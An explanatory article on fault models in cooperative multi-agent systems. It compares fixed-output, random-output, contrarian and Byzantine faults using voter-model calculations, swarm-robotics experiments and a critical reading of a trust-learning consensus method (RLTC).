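# Fixed-output and random-output faults in multi-agent learning: how the fault model shapes robustness tests

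## What is a faulty agent, and what does a fault model assume?

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or robots, called agents, that act in a shared environment. In a cooperative system, the agents work towards a common goal, such as holding a drone formation or agreeing on what a set of sensors has measured. Some agents eventually malfunction. A faulty agent is one whose messages or actions depart from the procedure it should follow, whatever the cause. An agent that follows the procedure is called reliable. To test how well a group copes with faulty agents, researchers put some into a simulation. This requires a fault model, which is a stated assumption about how faulty agents behave, when the faults occur and how many agents are faulty.

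To simulate a faulty agent, the programmer has to specify what it outputs at every step, because calling it "broken" doesn't determine its behavior. A short rule such as "always send 0" combines several separate choices about the fault.

### Learning, agreement and trust

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes part of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that the agent collects more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning several such learners share one environment, so each agent's reward depends on what the others do. *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally. Agent $i$ sees only a partial observation $o_i$ of the state $s$, chooses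 an action $a_i$, and tries to maximise the expected sum of its future rewards, with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The paper adds to this standard setup a function $p = F(s,t)$, the probability that a fault occurs in state $s$ at time $t$.

During training, an agent sometimes takes a random action to find out what happens, but it stops exploring during evaluation, when the experimenter records the score. Faulty agents can be present in either phase or both, and this affects what the results mean, because a team that trained alongside faulty members has had a chance to adapt to them. Shi and colleagues trained three agents to chase a fourth without any faults, then disabled one of the three at the fifth time step of a test. The task completion rate fell from 0.872 to 0.382. In the run they illustrate, the two working agents still approached the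 target but then hovered in a corner while it escaped.

Consensus is a simpler cooperative task, in which agents only have to agree on a value. *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Fung, Hailes and colleagues, 2022) places agents on a square grid, where each communicates with its immediate neighbours. Every agent holds a 0 or a 1, and the right answer is always 1. Each reliable agent starts at 1 with probability $p$. In every round, all agents send their values to their neighbours, and each reliable agent then replaces its value with one drawn at random from its own and those it received. An agent with four neighbours therefore has a one-in-five chance of adopting any particular neighbour's value. This is a variant of the voter model from opinion dynamics, in which each agent repeatedly copies a randomly chosen neighbour. Agents do not count votes, and none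 can see the whole grid.

An agent that copies from all its neighbours also copies from faulty ones. In trust-aware learning, the agent learns whose messages to heed. In the design of Fung and colleagues, each reliable agent keeps a trust score for every neighbour, with 1 meaning "heed" and 0 meaning "ignore". All scores start at 1, and after each round the agent may switch one score or leave them all unchanged. It earns +1 when it and all its neighbours hold the right value and −1 otherwise. It learns which scores to switch through Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward of each action in each situation. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines trust as "accepted dependence". A score of 1 fits this definition because the agent accepts that the neighbour's value may become its own.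 Other systems use graded scores.

### Faults, errors and failures

The same taxonomy distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is the incorrect part of a system's state, and a failure is the event in which the service that users receive departs from the correct one. If a sensor has a bad connection, the connection is the fault and the wrong number in the sensor's memory is the error. The sensor fails when it sends that number to a neighbour. The group has not failed yet, because the wrong number is still an error inside the group, which may or may not stop it from spreading.

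Fault models for learning agents describe a faulty agent's behaviour rather than the cause of the fault, because agents in a network can rarely observe the cause of a neighbour's trouble, as Fung and colleagues point out. *An Open-Source Wireless Sensor Node Platform with Active Node-Level Reliability* makes a similar distinction for sensors, between a data-centric view, which describes a fault by how the readings look, and a system-centric view, which starts from the flaw in the device. Flaws and readings do not match one to one, so knowing why a component will break does not tell a researcher which fault model to simulate. *Sensor Faults*, a study of readings from real deployments by Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan, reports that low battery voltage in one sensor network produced both constant and noisy temperature readings. Conversely, *CAFD*, a scheme for diagnosing sensor faults, lists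 hardware, communication and battery defects, as well as clipping, as possible triggers of a stuck sensor.

### The main fault models

The simplest fault is a crash, in which the agent stops. Shi and colleagues model it as the loss of movement, communication and perception together. A common physical example is a sensor node whose battery has run out and whose radio is dead. Adday, Subramaniam and colleagues (2022), in *Fault Tolerance Structures in Wireless Sensor Networks (WSNs)*, call this a hard fault and reserve "soft fault" for a node that keeps communicating but senses, processes or sends incorrect data. The effect of silence depends on how the receiver handles missing messages. On the grid, a silent neighbour would drop out of the random draw. If the receiver instead substitutes a default value, silence has the same effect as sending that value every time.

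In a fixed-output fault, the agent sends the same value or repeats the same action whatever happens around it. Sharma and colleagues show a chlorophyll sensor in a lake that reported four to five times the actual concentration after its analogue-to-digital converter broke. *Bugs with Features* (2025), a study of robot swarms, describes a robot that can no longer move but keeps broadcasting the periodic signal its neighbours use to judge it healthy. A fixed-output fault differs from an always-wrong fault, in which the output is incorrect every time, and the two coincide only while the right answer never changes.

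A random-output fault produces a fresh random value or action at every step. The nearest physical counterpart is a noisy sensor, such as the accelerometer in Sharma and colleagues' data whose readings scattered more widely when its supply voltage dropped. But a noisy sensor usually reports the true signal plus a disturbance, so the average of many readings can still be close to the truth. The random fault in Fung and colleagues' supplementary experiments is more severe than this kind of noise. It is a coin flip between 0 and 1, unaffected by anything else, so its average is one half whatever the right answer is.

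Sensor researchers test these cases separately. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) scores forecasting models on eight scenarios, including separate ones for missing data, a stuck sensor and added noise.

The remaining two models have no obvious counterpart in worn-out hardware. A contrarian always opposes the majority it sees. If the right answer is 1, a contrarian sends 0 when most of its neighbours are right and 1 when most of them are wrong, so in the second case it helps the group. The term comes from opinion dynamics, where Galam (2003), in *Contrarian Deterministic Effect*, studied groups whose ordinary members adopt the local majority opinion while contrarians oppose it.

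A worst-case fault, also called a Byzantine fault, places no restriction on behaviour. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals around an enemy city who must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat. Loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, and traitors can do anything. A traitorous commander can send "attack" to one lieutenant and "retreat" to another. When the lieutenants compare orders, neither can tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant is lying. With unsigned messages, no procedure guarantees agreement unless more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. Avizienis and colleagues use "Byzantine" more narrowly, for failures that different users perceive differently. In the broad sense, the worst case includes every other fault model, so a proof for the worst case also applies to the others.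 A simulation gives less assurance, because the programmer has to choose a particular behaviour for the traitors.

### The assumptions inside a fault model

Each of these names bundles together several assumptions that a researcher could vary one at a time.

The most visible assumption in a fault model is the error rate, meaning how often the output is wrong. Real rates vary widely. In the deployments that Sharma and colleagues examined, faults affected less than 0.01% of the samples in one six-month dataset and close to 20% in a three-month one. Those figures average over healthy and faulty sensors, so they don't measure how often a broken sensor errs, but they give little reason to treat 50% or 100% as a natural setting.

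Whether an error at one step carries over to the next is a separate assumption. Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *FRL-FI*, flipped random bits in the policies of agents that learn to cross grid mazes and share what they learn through a central server. They varied the share of bits flipped independently of how long the damage lasted, which was either a single action (a fault in a read register) or all later actions (a fault in memory). Faults that spoiled a single action had a negligible effect on success. The researchers' explanation is that later actions could correct the mistake.

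Some faults depend on the truth and others do not. *Efficient Sensor Fault Detection Using Group Testing* (2015) tests four kinds of sensor fault: spikes, drift, excessive noise and a non-linear distortion. Only the distortion is a function of the signal the sensor should report. An agent that always sends 0 and one that flips a coin both produce output that is independent of the truth. An always-wrong agent's output does depend on the truth when the right answer changes, because it has to track that answer to miss it every time. If there are only two possible values, a neighbour could recover the truth by inverting the agent's messages. A contrarian's output depends on other agents, so its error rate shifts with the state of the group rather than being a fixed setting.

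A fault model also makes an assumption about whether faulty agents coordinate. Lamport's traitors may act together, whereas most hardware faults presumably do not, and Sharma and colleagues found no correlation in space or time among the faults in their data. Avizienis and colleagues mention an exception, a burst of electromagnetic radiation that upsets several components at once. Faulty agents can also resemble a coalition without coordinating. Two agents that always send 0 agree in every round, while two independent coin-flippers agree in about half of them. Fault models can also differ in whether a faulty agent sends the same value to all its neighbours. The coin-flipper on the grid draws one value per round and sends it to everyone. If it drew a separate value for each neighbour, its failures would count as Byzantine in the narrow sense, although "random output" would describe them equally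 well.

A fault model also assumes when a fault starts and how long it lasts. *Tureis* (2026), a system for handling sensor faults in smart homes, models a stuck sensor as a reading that equals a constant $s$ from time $\tau$ until $\tau + \Delta$ and is correct otherwise, so the start, duration and stuck value are separate parameters. Adday and colleagues distinguish permanent faults from transient ones, which appear briefly and vanish, and from intermittent ones, which recur over a long period. The faulty agents on the consensus grid are faulty in every round, which is the simplest choice and gives a learner the most evidence about them. When a fault starts also matters in training. Wan and colleagues found that a low rate of bit flips early in training did no harm because the system had time to recover.

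### Error rate and persistence are easy to confuse

The two faults Fung and colleagues used differ on two of these assumptions. The table compares the faults on a task where the right answer is always 1 and on a task where it is 0 or 1 equally often.

| | Always sends 0 | Flips a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, right answer always 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Error rate, right answer 0 or 1 equally often | 50% | 50% |
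| Output from one round to the next | The same value | A fresh draw |

When the right answer is always 1, the first agent is wrong every time, while the coin-flipper is wrong about half the time. The first agent's errors also continue without a break. Fung and colleagues found that groups did better against the coin-flipper, and they attributed this to the faulty agents being right half the time. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it, because the persistence of the errors changed along with the error rate and either could be the reason.

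Varying the right answer removes one of the two differences. If the experimenter redraws the answer at random for each episode of 30 rounds, the length used on the grid, the fixed-output agent is wrong in every round of about half the episodes and in no rounds of the rest. The coin-flipper is wrong in about 15 rounds of nearly every episode, and in all 30 only about once in a billion episodes. Their average error rates are equal, and only the grouping of the errors differs. Redrawing the answer every round would remove that difference too, because the fixed-output agent's errors would be as unpredictable as the coin-flipper's, even though it would still send 0 every time.

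A formula from swarm robotics shows how a single setting can change both the error rate and the persistence of a fault. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) models the error in a robot's position data as $f(t) = o\,s(t)\,w(t)$, where $o$ is a constant offset, $s(t)$ equals 1 with probability $P_f$ and 0 otherwise, and $w(t)$ marks the period during which the fault is active. Within that period the error has mean $P_f\,o$ and variance $P_f(1-P_f)\,o^2$. At $P_f = 1$ the variance is zero and the fault is a steady offset. At $P_f = 0.5$ the variance is at its largest and the offset comes and goes at random. Lowering $P_f$ from 1 to 0.5 therefore halves the error rate and also makes the error less persistent.

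An agent that flips a coin once, at the start of an episode, and sends the result in every round would separate error rate from persistence on the consensus grid. If the right answer is always 1, this agent is wrong 50% of the time across many episodes, like an agent that flips a coin every round, but it repeats the same output within each episode, like a fixed-output agent.

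## What do fixed and random outputs do to a group that trusts every member?

A group that trusts every member does not filter out faulty messages, so they have their full effect. In such a group on the consensus grid of Fung and colleagues, all trust scores stay at 1, and each reliable agent keeps copying at random from itself and all its neighbours. A short calculation then gives the expected success rate, which is the share of reliable agents that hold the correct value. It also separates the effect of how often a faulty agent is wrong from the effect of how long its errors last.

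### Tracing a value back to its source

Reliable agents only copy, so any value that one holds after round $t$ can be traced to its source. The agent copied the value in that round from itself or a neighbour. If the supplier was reliable, it had copied the value one round earlier in the same way. Tracing the copies back leads either to a faulty agent, which produced the value, or to a value that a reliable agent held at the start.

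Let $s$ be the probability that the trail ends at a reliable agent's starting value. Starting values are right with probability $p$. Let $q$ be the probability that a faulty agent's message is right, which is 0 for an always-wrong agent and 1/2 for a coin-flipper. The expected success rate is then $ps + q(1-s)$, or

$$q + (p-q)s.$$

The formula holds because an agent chooses whom to copy without considering the other agents' values, so right and wrong values spread equally easily. It doesn't hold for agents that count votes, and it doesn't cover contrarians, which have no fixed $q$.

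The formula does not include how persistent the errors are. Two faulty agents whose messages are right equally often lead to the same expected success in every round, even if one repeats itself and the other changes constantly. So for agents that trust everyone, the whole difference in average success comes from the error rate, which is the reason Fung and colleagues gave for the milder effect of coin-flippers. The error rate may not explain the whole difference for agents that learn whom to trust, because their scores depend on what each neighbour has sent before.

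In a finite network, $s$ falls to 0 if every reliable agent is linked to a faulty one through some chain of neighbours. Suppose that every reliable agent is within $d$ steps of a faulty one and that no agent has more than $k$ neighbours. A trail takes any particular step with probability at least $1/(k+1)$, so over any $d$ rounds it reaches a faulty agent with probability at least $1/(k+1)^d$. Its chance of avoiding all faulty agents therefore tends to 0 as the number of rounds grows. Success then tends to 0 under always-wrong faults and to 1/2 under coin flips, whatever the starting values.

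Fotouhi and Rabbat (2012), in *The Effect of Exogenous Inputs and Defiant Agents on Opinion Dynamics*, cite an earlier proof that starting values lose their influence in the voter model on any network with agents that never change their value. They also cite a result that a single such agent brings all the others to its value on a line or a flat lattice, but not on an infinite lattice of three or more dimensions, where a random walk can wander off and never reach the faulty agent.

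### A faulty agent and two reliable ones

The smallest example with some structure is a line of three agents: a faulty agent, then A, then B. A receives values from the faulty agent and B, so it draws from three values, including its own. B receives a value only from A, so it draws from two.

Let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the probabilities that the values of A and B after round $t$ trace back to a reliable start. Both start at 1. A avoids the faulty agent in a given round only if it draws from itself or from B, so $a_{t+1} = (a_t + b_t)/3$. For B, $b_{t+1} = (a_t + b_t)/2$. Adding the two equations, we find that the sum is multiplied by 5/6 each round, so $s$, averaged over A and B, is exactly $(5/6)^t$.

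After ten rounds, $s$ is about 0.16. If each agent starts right with probability 0.9, expected success is about 0.15 ($0.9 \times 0.16$) when the faulty agent is always wrong and about 0.56 ($0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.16$) when it flips a coin. B does slightly better than A in both cases because it is one step further from the fault.

The position of the faulty agent changes how quickly $s$ shrinks. If it sits between A and B, each of them draws only from its own value and the faulty one, and $s$ becomes $(1/2)^t$. After ten rounds, only about one value in a thousand still traces back to a reliable agent's starting value. Adding a second always-wrong agent at the far end of the original line has a similar but weaker effect, with $s = (2/3)^t$. The group ends up in the same final state in both cases as it did in the original line.

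The two faults also differ in whether A and B settle on a shared value, which averages don't show. If the right answer is 1 and the faulty agent always sends 0, A and B eventually both hold 0, and no later draw can change that. If the faulty agent flips coins, they never settle. When A and B agree, B can only copy the shared value, but A changes to the other value with probability 1/6, because it draws the faulty agent's message with probability 1/3 and that message differs from the shared value with probability 1/2. An agreement therefore lasts six rounds on average. When they disagree, each is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 after the next round, so they agree again with probability 1/2 and a disagreement lasts two rounds on average. In the long run they agree three-quarters of the time, half of that on the right answer and half on the wrong one.

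A faulty agent that flips a coin once and then repeats the result produces the same average success as one that flips every round, but the group behaves differently. A and B settle on the value it repeats, which is right in half of all episodes and wrong in the other half. A contrarian at the end of the line, which in the table is assumed always to send the opposite of A's current value, produces a third pattern with the same long-run average.

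| Faulty agent's output | Average success | Both right | Both wrong | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fresh coin flip every round | 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| One coin flip, then repeated | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Opposite of A's value | 1/2 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 2/5 |

The last three rows all have an average success of one half, but the group reaches a lasting decision in one, drifts between decisions in another and disagrees 40% of the time in the third. A test that reports only average success at the end of each episode cannot show these differences.

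### How many faulty agents, and of what kind

In larger groups, the number of faulty agents determines how much of the difference between the faults appears in a test of fixed length. Suppose 100 agents all hear one another and $f$ of them are faulty. A reliable agent then draws from all 100 values, so $s = (1 - f/100)^t$. The next table gives expected success after 30 rounds, the length of an episode on the grid, again with $p = 0.9$.

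| Faulty agents out of 100 | $s$ after 30 rounds | Always wrong | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

For any value of $p$, success under coin flips exceeds success under always-wrong faults by $(1-s)/2$. This gap starts at zero and grows to one half as the faulty agents' influence spreads. With one faulty agent in 100, the gap is only 13 percentage points after 30 rounds, but it approaches 50 points in longer tests. A researcher who ran only the 30-round test could wrongly conclude that the kind of fault hardly matters.

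When a group contains several kinds of faulty agent, $q$ is an average over them. If everyone hears everyone, a trail is equally likely to end at any of the faulty agents. One always-wrong agent and one coin-flipper then give $q = 1/4$, and long-run success is 25%. On other networks, the average gives more weight to faulty agents where more trails end.

### Zealots and noise in the voter model

Physicists who study opinion dynamics have worked for decades on fixed-output agents, which they call zealots. They usually ask when a few zealots can keep a population from agreeing. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) adds zealots for each of two opinions to a voter model whose members update one at a time. If everyone can hear everyone, the long-run average share of the population that holds an opinion equals that opinion's share of the zealots. With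 one zealot for the right value and three for the wrong one, the average is 25% right, however many ordinary voters there are. The average approaches its long-run value exponentially, at a rate equal to the zealots' share of the population. Both results match the copying formula, with $q$ as the fraction of zealots that hold the right value.

The number of zealots affects both the speed and how far the population strays from its average. Let $m$ be the difference between the shares of the two opinions, $Z$ the number of zealots on each side and $c$ the share of ordinary voters. Mobilia and colleagues found that the long-run probability of $m$ is proportional to $(1/c - m^2)^{Z-1}$. With one zealot on each side, the exponent is zero, so every division of the population is equally likely. With more, the distribution narrows around an even split, and its width shrinks as $1/\sqrt{Z}$. Population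 size barely affects the distribution, so a handful of opposed zealots can keep a very large population from forming a stable majority.

The zealots' positions also affect this spread. In simulations on a square lattice, two opposed zealots placed next to each other largely cancelled each other out, and the population spent most of its time near agreement on one value or the other. Placing them as far apart as possible gave results close to the average over random positions.

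Opposed zealots are relevant to random-output faults because, to an agent that copies it, a coin-flipper is the same as a random choice between a zealot that always sends 1 and one that always sends 0. A related result holds in the noisy voter model, where each agent copies others at a rate $h$ and also changes its value spontaneously at a rate $a$. *Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model* (Khalil, San Miguel and Toral, 2017) shows that adding equal numbers of opposed zealots to this model has exactly the same effect as raising $a$ and lowering $h$. The review *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) likewise classes spontaneous change and stubbornness as two forms of independence from what others think.

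Without zealots, the noisy voter model's behavior depends on how $a/h$ compares with $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of agents. When $a/h$ is below $1/N$, the group spends most of its time close to unanimity and occasionally switches from one value to the other. When $a/h$ is above $1/N$, both values coexist. When $a/h$ equals $1/N$, every split of the agents between the two values is equally likely.

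These results suggest how many coin-flippers it takes to keep a group from agreeing. Suppose $f$ coin-flippers join $N$ reliable agents, everyone hears everyone, and a coin-flipper flips again each time it is copied. An agent copies a coin-flipper with probability $f/(N+f)$, and substituting this into the equations of Khalil and colleagues gives an effective $a/h$ of $f/(2N)$. With one coin-flipper, the group is therefore usually near unanimity but periodically switches to the opposite choice, as A and B do on the line. Two put the group at the boundary between near unanimity and division, and three or more keep it divided most of the time. Average success is one half in each case. On the grid, where neighbours share each flip, agreement would probably be somewhat more common than this estimate implies.

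With 200 agents and two zealots on each side, the formula of Khalil and colleagues implies that near-unanimity remains possible at low noise as long as the zealots directly influence no more than about half the group. A zealot that cannot win outright can therefore do better by influencing few agents rather than many, because most of the group then shares its value for long periods instead of staying permanently split in half.

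Contrarians divide a group more effectively than noise does. *The noisy voter model under the influence of contrarians* (Khalil and Toral, 2018) studies contrarians that pick another agent at random and adopt the opposite of its value. With fewer than four contrarians, the population can still spend most of its time near unanimity if noise is low and the contrarians change their values slowly enough. With four or more, it spends most of its time split between the two values. A population made up entirely of contrarians stays closer to an even split than one driven by noise alone, and adding noise weakens this effect. In the line example, too, A and B disagree more often beside a contrarian than beside a coin-flipper.

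### Zealots, random robots and contrarians in swarms

Experiments with robot swarms test whether these patterns hold when agents move around, hear only those nearby and can partly judge the answer themselves. Canciani, Talamali and colleagues (2019), in *Keep calm and vote on*, simulated 100 robots that had to find two, four or six sites and agree on the best one. Up to 20% of the robots were malicious. A robot could measure a site's quality only when it was close by, and with some error. A decision required 80% of the swarm to favour the same site, and a run lasted at most 10,000 time steps.

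The researchers compared four existing decision rules. In the first, a robot copies one random neighbour and advertises better sites more often, which makes robots more likely to copy the right answer. The second is the same except that the robot copies the most common opinion among the messages it receives. The third uses cross-inhibition, a mechanism honeybees use to choose a new nest. A robot that hears a conflicting opinion drops its own and becomes undecided, and only undecided robots adopt new opinions. In the fourth, a robot changes its opinion only if three randomly chosen messages all agree. The researchers then built a fifth rule that combines majority voting with cross-inhibition.

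The malicious robots came in three kinds. Zealots all promoted the same inferior site. "Wishy-washy" robots changed their opinion at every step regardless of anything around them, which makes them random-output agents. Contrarians adopted the least popular opinion among the messages they received. All three kinds broadcast at every time step, whereas an ordinary robot broadcast less often if its site was poor.

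Each of the three kinds of fault caused a different failure. Zealots led the swarm to choose an inferior site. Under most of the rules, when there were four sites, five zealots among the 100 robots were enough to make the swarm choose a site only 40% as good as the best one. Random robots caused deadlock, in which no site reached the required 80%, and even a few had a much larger effect when there were more sites. Contrarians mostly delayed the decision, although long delays also reduced accuracy.

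This agrees with the copying model on the main point, that coordinated fixed outputs produce a wrong agreement and random outputs prevent a lasting one. The result calls for some caution because the researchers designed each attack to cause a particular kind of failure. The requirement of 80% support for a decision also contributes to the failures. If malicious robots count towards the 80%, then with 20 zealots an inferior site needs the support of only 60 of the 80 ordinary robots, while the best site needs all 80. With 20 random robots and six sites, about three of the random robots favour the best site at any moment, so it still needs roughly 77 of the 80 ordinary robots. Under a lower quorum, some of the deadlocks might have counted as correct decisions.

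Contrarians appear less disruptive here than in the noisy voter model, possibly because the researchers defined them differently. A robot that picks the least popular opinion among its messages joins the majority once all the messages agree, whereas a contrarian in Khalil and Toral's model keeps disagreeing. Two systems reported as robust to "contrarians" may therefore have been tested against faults of quite different strength.

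No rule did best in every condition. The two rules that used majority voting, one with cross-inhibition and one without, did best against zealots. Against contrarians, majority voting and cross-inhibition each helped, and the rule that combined them did best. The rule that required three matching messages did poorly in most conditions, and when there were many sites or the sites differed little in quality, it failed to reach a decision even without an attack. Canciani and colleagues also ran 20 preliminary trials with 50 small physical robots called Kilobots, using the two cross-inhibition rules and five contrarians. The results agreed with the simulations, but the trials did not include zealots or random robots.

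### Why majority voting and cross-inhibition help

An agent that copies one random message adopts a wrong value with probability $y$, where $y$ is the share of messages that are wrong. An agent that takes the majority of three random messages does so with probability $3y^2 - 2y^3$. Taking the majority therefore lowers the error rate to 2.8% when 10% of messages are wrong, but raises it to 65% when 60% are wrong.

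We can use this to work out how many faulty agents a majority rule can withstand. Consider a large group in which everyone can hear everyone, all reliable agents start right and a share $\varphi$ of all agents are always wrong. If the group settles, the share of wrong messages must satisfy $y = \varphi + (1-\varphi)(3y^2 - 2y^3)$. One solution is $y = 1$, where everyone is wrong. The others satisfy $\varphi = u/(1+u)$ with $u = y(1-2y)$. Since $u$ is never larger than 1/8, they exist only if $\varphi$ is at most 1/9. Most of the group stays right when $\varphi$ is below this limit, but the whole group ends up wrong when it is above. The same reasoning for coin-flippers gives a limit of 1/3, beyond which the group divides evenly.

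Cross-inhibition has a similar effect even though each robot still listens to a single random message. A robot must hear the opposing opinion twice before it changes sides, first to drop its own opinion and then to adopt the other. The table compares the limits under the same assumptions, with undecided agents sending nothing.

| Rule | Always-wrong agents tolerated | Coin-flippers tolerated |
|---|---|---|
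| Copy one random message | None | None |
| Majority of three random messages | Up to 11% of the group | Up to 33% |
| One random message with cross-inhibition | Up to 13% | Up to 40% |

With 10% always-wrong agents, the majority rule keeps about 93% of the reliable agents right. Cross-inhibition has a slightly higher limit but leaves only about 85% right, with 2% wrong and 13% undecided. Under both rules, the group withstands about three times as many coin-flippers as always-wrong agents. A test with 20% faulty agents would therefore show near-perfect robustness to random outputs and total failure under fixed ones, while a test with 5% would show little difference between them.

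These limits apply to a group that already agrees on the right answer. The robots in the experiments of Canciani and colleagues began with no opinion and heard the zealots while still looking for the sites, which may be why five zealots did so much damage. Both rules also protect a wrong agreement once it forms. In *Collective Robustness of Heterogeneous Decision-Makers Against Stubborn Individuals*, Antonic, Zakir and colleagues (2024) describe earlier comparisons in which swarms with cross-inhibition reached consensus quickly, but swarms whose robots switched opinions directly chose the better option more reliably.

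Antonic and colleagues combined the two ways of selecting a message, random choice and majority, with the two ways of updating an opinion, direct switching and cross-inhibition. They modeled each swarm with differential equations for the shares of robots that hold each of two opinions, and varied the number of zealots up to half the number of ordinary robots. In general, robots that pooled more messages decided faster and withstood zealots better, but had to process more communication. Swarms in which only some robots used majority voting could perform well with less communication.

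Their equations also show how much robots gain from being able to judge quality. Suppose that all zealots promote the poorer of two options and that ordinary robots copy one random message and switch directly. Let $z$ be the number of zealots divided by the number of ordinary robots, and $r$ the quality of the poorer option relative to the better one. In the long run, the share of ordinary robots that favour the better option is $1 - z/(1-r)$ if $z < 1-r$, and zero otherwise. If the poorer option is 80% as good and there is one zealot for every ten ordinary robots, half of the ordinary robots end up favouring the better option. If it is only 40% as good, the share rises to 83%.

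If the robots cannot tell the options apart, $r$ is effectively 1 and any number of zealots is enough to eliminate the better option, as on the consensus grid. If only some robots can measure quality, the swarm falls between these cases, and adding more of these informed robots raises the number of zealots needed to mislead it. A single fixed fault therefore causes complete collapse on the grid partly because of the task, which gives reliable agents no new evidence about the right answer after the first round.

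Researchers have begun to relax the remaining assumptions. *Heterogeneous mean-field analysis of best-of-n decision making in networks with zealots* (Njougouo, Carletti and colleagues) extends the problem from populations in which anyone can meet anyone to networks. *Bio-inspired decision making in swarms under biases from stubborn robots, corrupted communication* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) covers stubborn robots, corrupted messages and robots that discover options independently. Corrupted messages matter for the choice of fault model because the robot that sends them may be working perfectly, so a neighbour that stops listening to it also loses a source of good information.

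## What happened when agents learned whom to trust under both kinds of fault?

Fung, Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi studied whether agents on the consensus grid can learn which neighbours to ignore, in a paper released in 2022 and revised in 2024. Ignoring a neighbour can shut out a faulty agent, but it may also shut out a good source. Their method is called Reinforcement Learning-based Trusted Consensus (RLTC). In the main experiments the faulty agents always sent 0, and in a supplementary test they sent 0 or 1 at random. RLTC agents did better than agents that trust everyone against both kinds of fault, and success was generally higher against the random faults. It is less clear whether the agents learned which neighbours were faulty.

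### How RLTC works

In each of an episode's 30 rounds, a reliable agent copies a value from itself or a neighbour it heeds, and then decides whether to switch one of its trust scores. It then receives its reward of +1 or −1, depending on whether its whole neighbourhood is right. Learning affects only the choice of switch. The agent keeps a table with an entry $Q(x,a)$ for every situation $x$ and action $a$, which estimates the total reward that will follow if it takes $a$ in $x$. After each round of training, it moves the entry it has just used towards the reward $r$ plus the best estimate for the new situation $x'$:

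$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow Q(x,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',a') - Q(x,a)\right]$$

Fung and colleagues set the step size $\alpha$ to 0.03 and the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.999. A reward 30 rounds away therefore counts almost as much as an immediate one, so each agent in effect tries to maximise the number of rounds in which its whole neighbourhood is right. The agents use independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns its own table and treats the others as part of its environment.

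The situation $x$ consists only of the agent's own trust scores. The agent does not use its own value, the messages it has received or the round number when choosing an action. An agent with four neighbours has $2^4 = 16$ possible combinations of scores and five actions for each, so its table has 80 entries. The table for an agent with two neighbours has 12.

After training, the agents stop exploring and always take the action with the highest estimate. Each action depends only on the scores, and every episode begins from the same scores, so an agent repeats the same sequence of switches in every episode, whatever its neighbours send. It might drop its left-hand neighbour after the first round, drop the one above after the second, and then change nothing. The agent has learned a fixed sequence for its place on the grid rather than how to judge a neighbour.

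Agents may also have explored less than one would expect from such long training. The probability of a random action starts at 0.3 and is multiplied by 0.9996 at each time step. If the code follows this rule, the probability falls to 1% of its starting value within 400 of the 20,000 training episodes, and each agent takes only about 750 random actions over all of training. If the code instead lowers the probability once per episode, the same decline takes about 11,500 episodes.

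### The experiments and their results

Fung and colleagues used grids of 9 and 16 agents. They varied the share of reliable agents (25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) and the starting noise, which is the probability $1-p$ that a reliable agent begins with the wrong value (0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3). They ran each combination 30 times with different random seeds. In each run, they placed the reliable and faulty agents at random, trained the group for 20,000 episodes and evaluated it for another 2,000.

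They compared RLTC with two baselines that don't learn. In the trust-all baseline, every score stays at 1. In the oracle baseline, each reliable agent knows from the start which neighbours are reliable and listens only to those. They averaged the success rate over all the rounds of an episode. Including the early rounds raises the average for a method that lets faulty values spread over time, such as trust-all, but not for the oracle, because its agents never copy a faulty value.

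When unreliable agents always sent 0, success under both RLTC and trust-all rose with the share of reliable agents. RLTC had higher success rates than trust-all, and Fung and colleagues describe the improvement as statistically significant. They plot the success rates but don't list them, so the size of the difference is less clear than its direction. Trends were similar in the 9-agent and 16-agent grids.

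Fung and colleagues also found from the trust scores that RLTC agents trusted more of their neighbours as the share of reliable agents rose. But the agents trusted far fewer neighbours than the oracle did, and they often kept their own value instead of adopting a neighbour's. Frequently, one reliable agent trusted another that ignored it. Fung and colleagues consider this lack of mutual trust the method's main limitation, and attribute it to the difficulty of coordinating when each agent updates its scores independently.

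They then tested larger grids, from 25 to 100 agents, with 75% reliable agents and a starting noise of 0.3. Performance stayed about the same. Each agent learns from its immediate neighbours, so its table does not grow with the grid, and the mix of reliable and faulty agents around it hardly changes.

In the supplementary test, which used 16 agents, the faulty agents output a fresh coin flip in every round instead of a constant 0. Success rates were generally higher than before, and RLTC again scored significantly higher than trust-all. Fung and colleagues conclude that their method works for more than one type of failure. The test supports the narrower claim that groups trained and evaluated against coin-flippers do better with RLTC than with full trust. In their main paper, they describe the random faulty agents as sometimes updating their value incorrectly, which could suggest occasional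 slips, but the faulty agents in the test ignored their neighbours completely and were wrong half the time.

### Would ignoring everyone have worked as well?

The copying formula for expected success, $q + (p-q)s$, still holds when agents learn whom to trust. As before, $q$ is the probability that a faulty agent's message is right, and $s$ is the probability that a reliable agent's value traces back to a reliable agent's starting value. The formula holds if agents choose whom to copy without regard to the values being passed around, and a trained RLTC agent does not see those values when it chooses. Switching trust scores can change $s$ but cannot make right values spread more easily than wrong ones.

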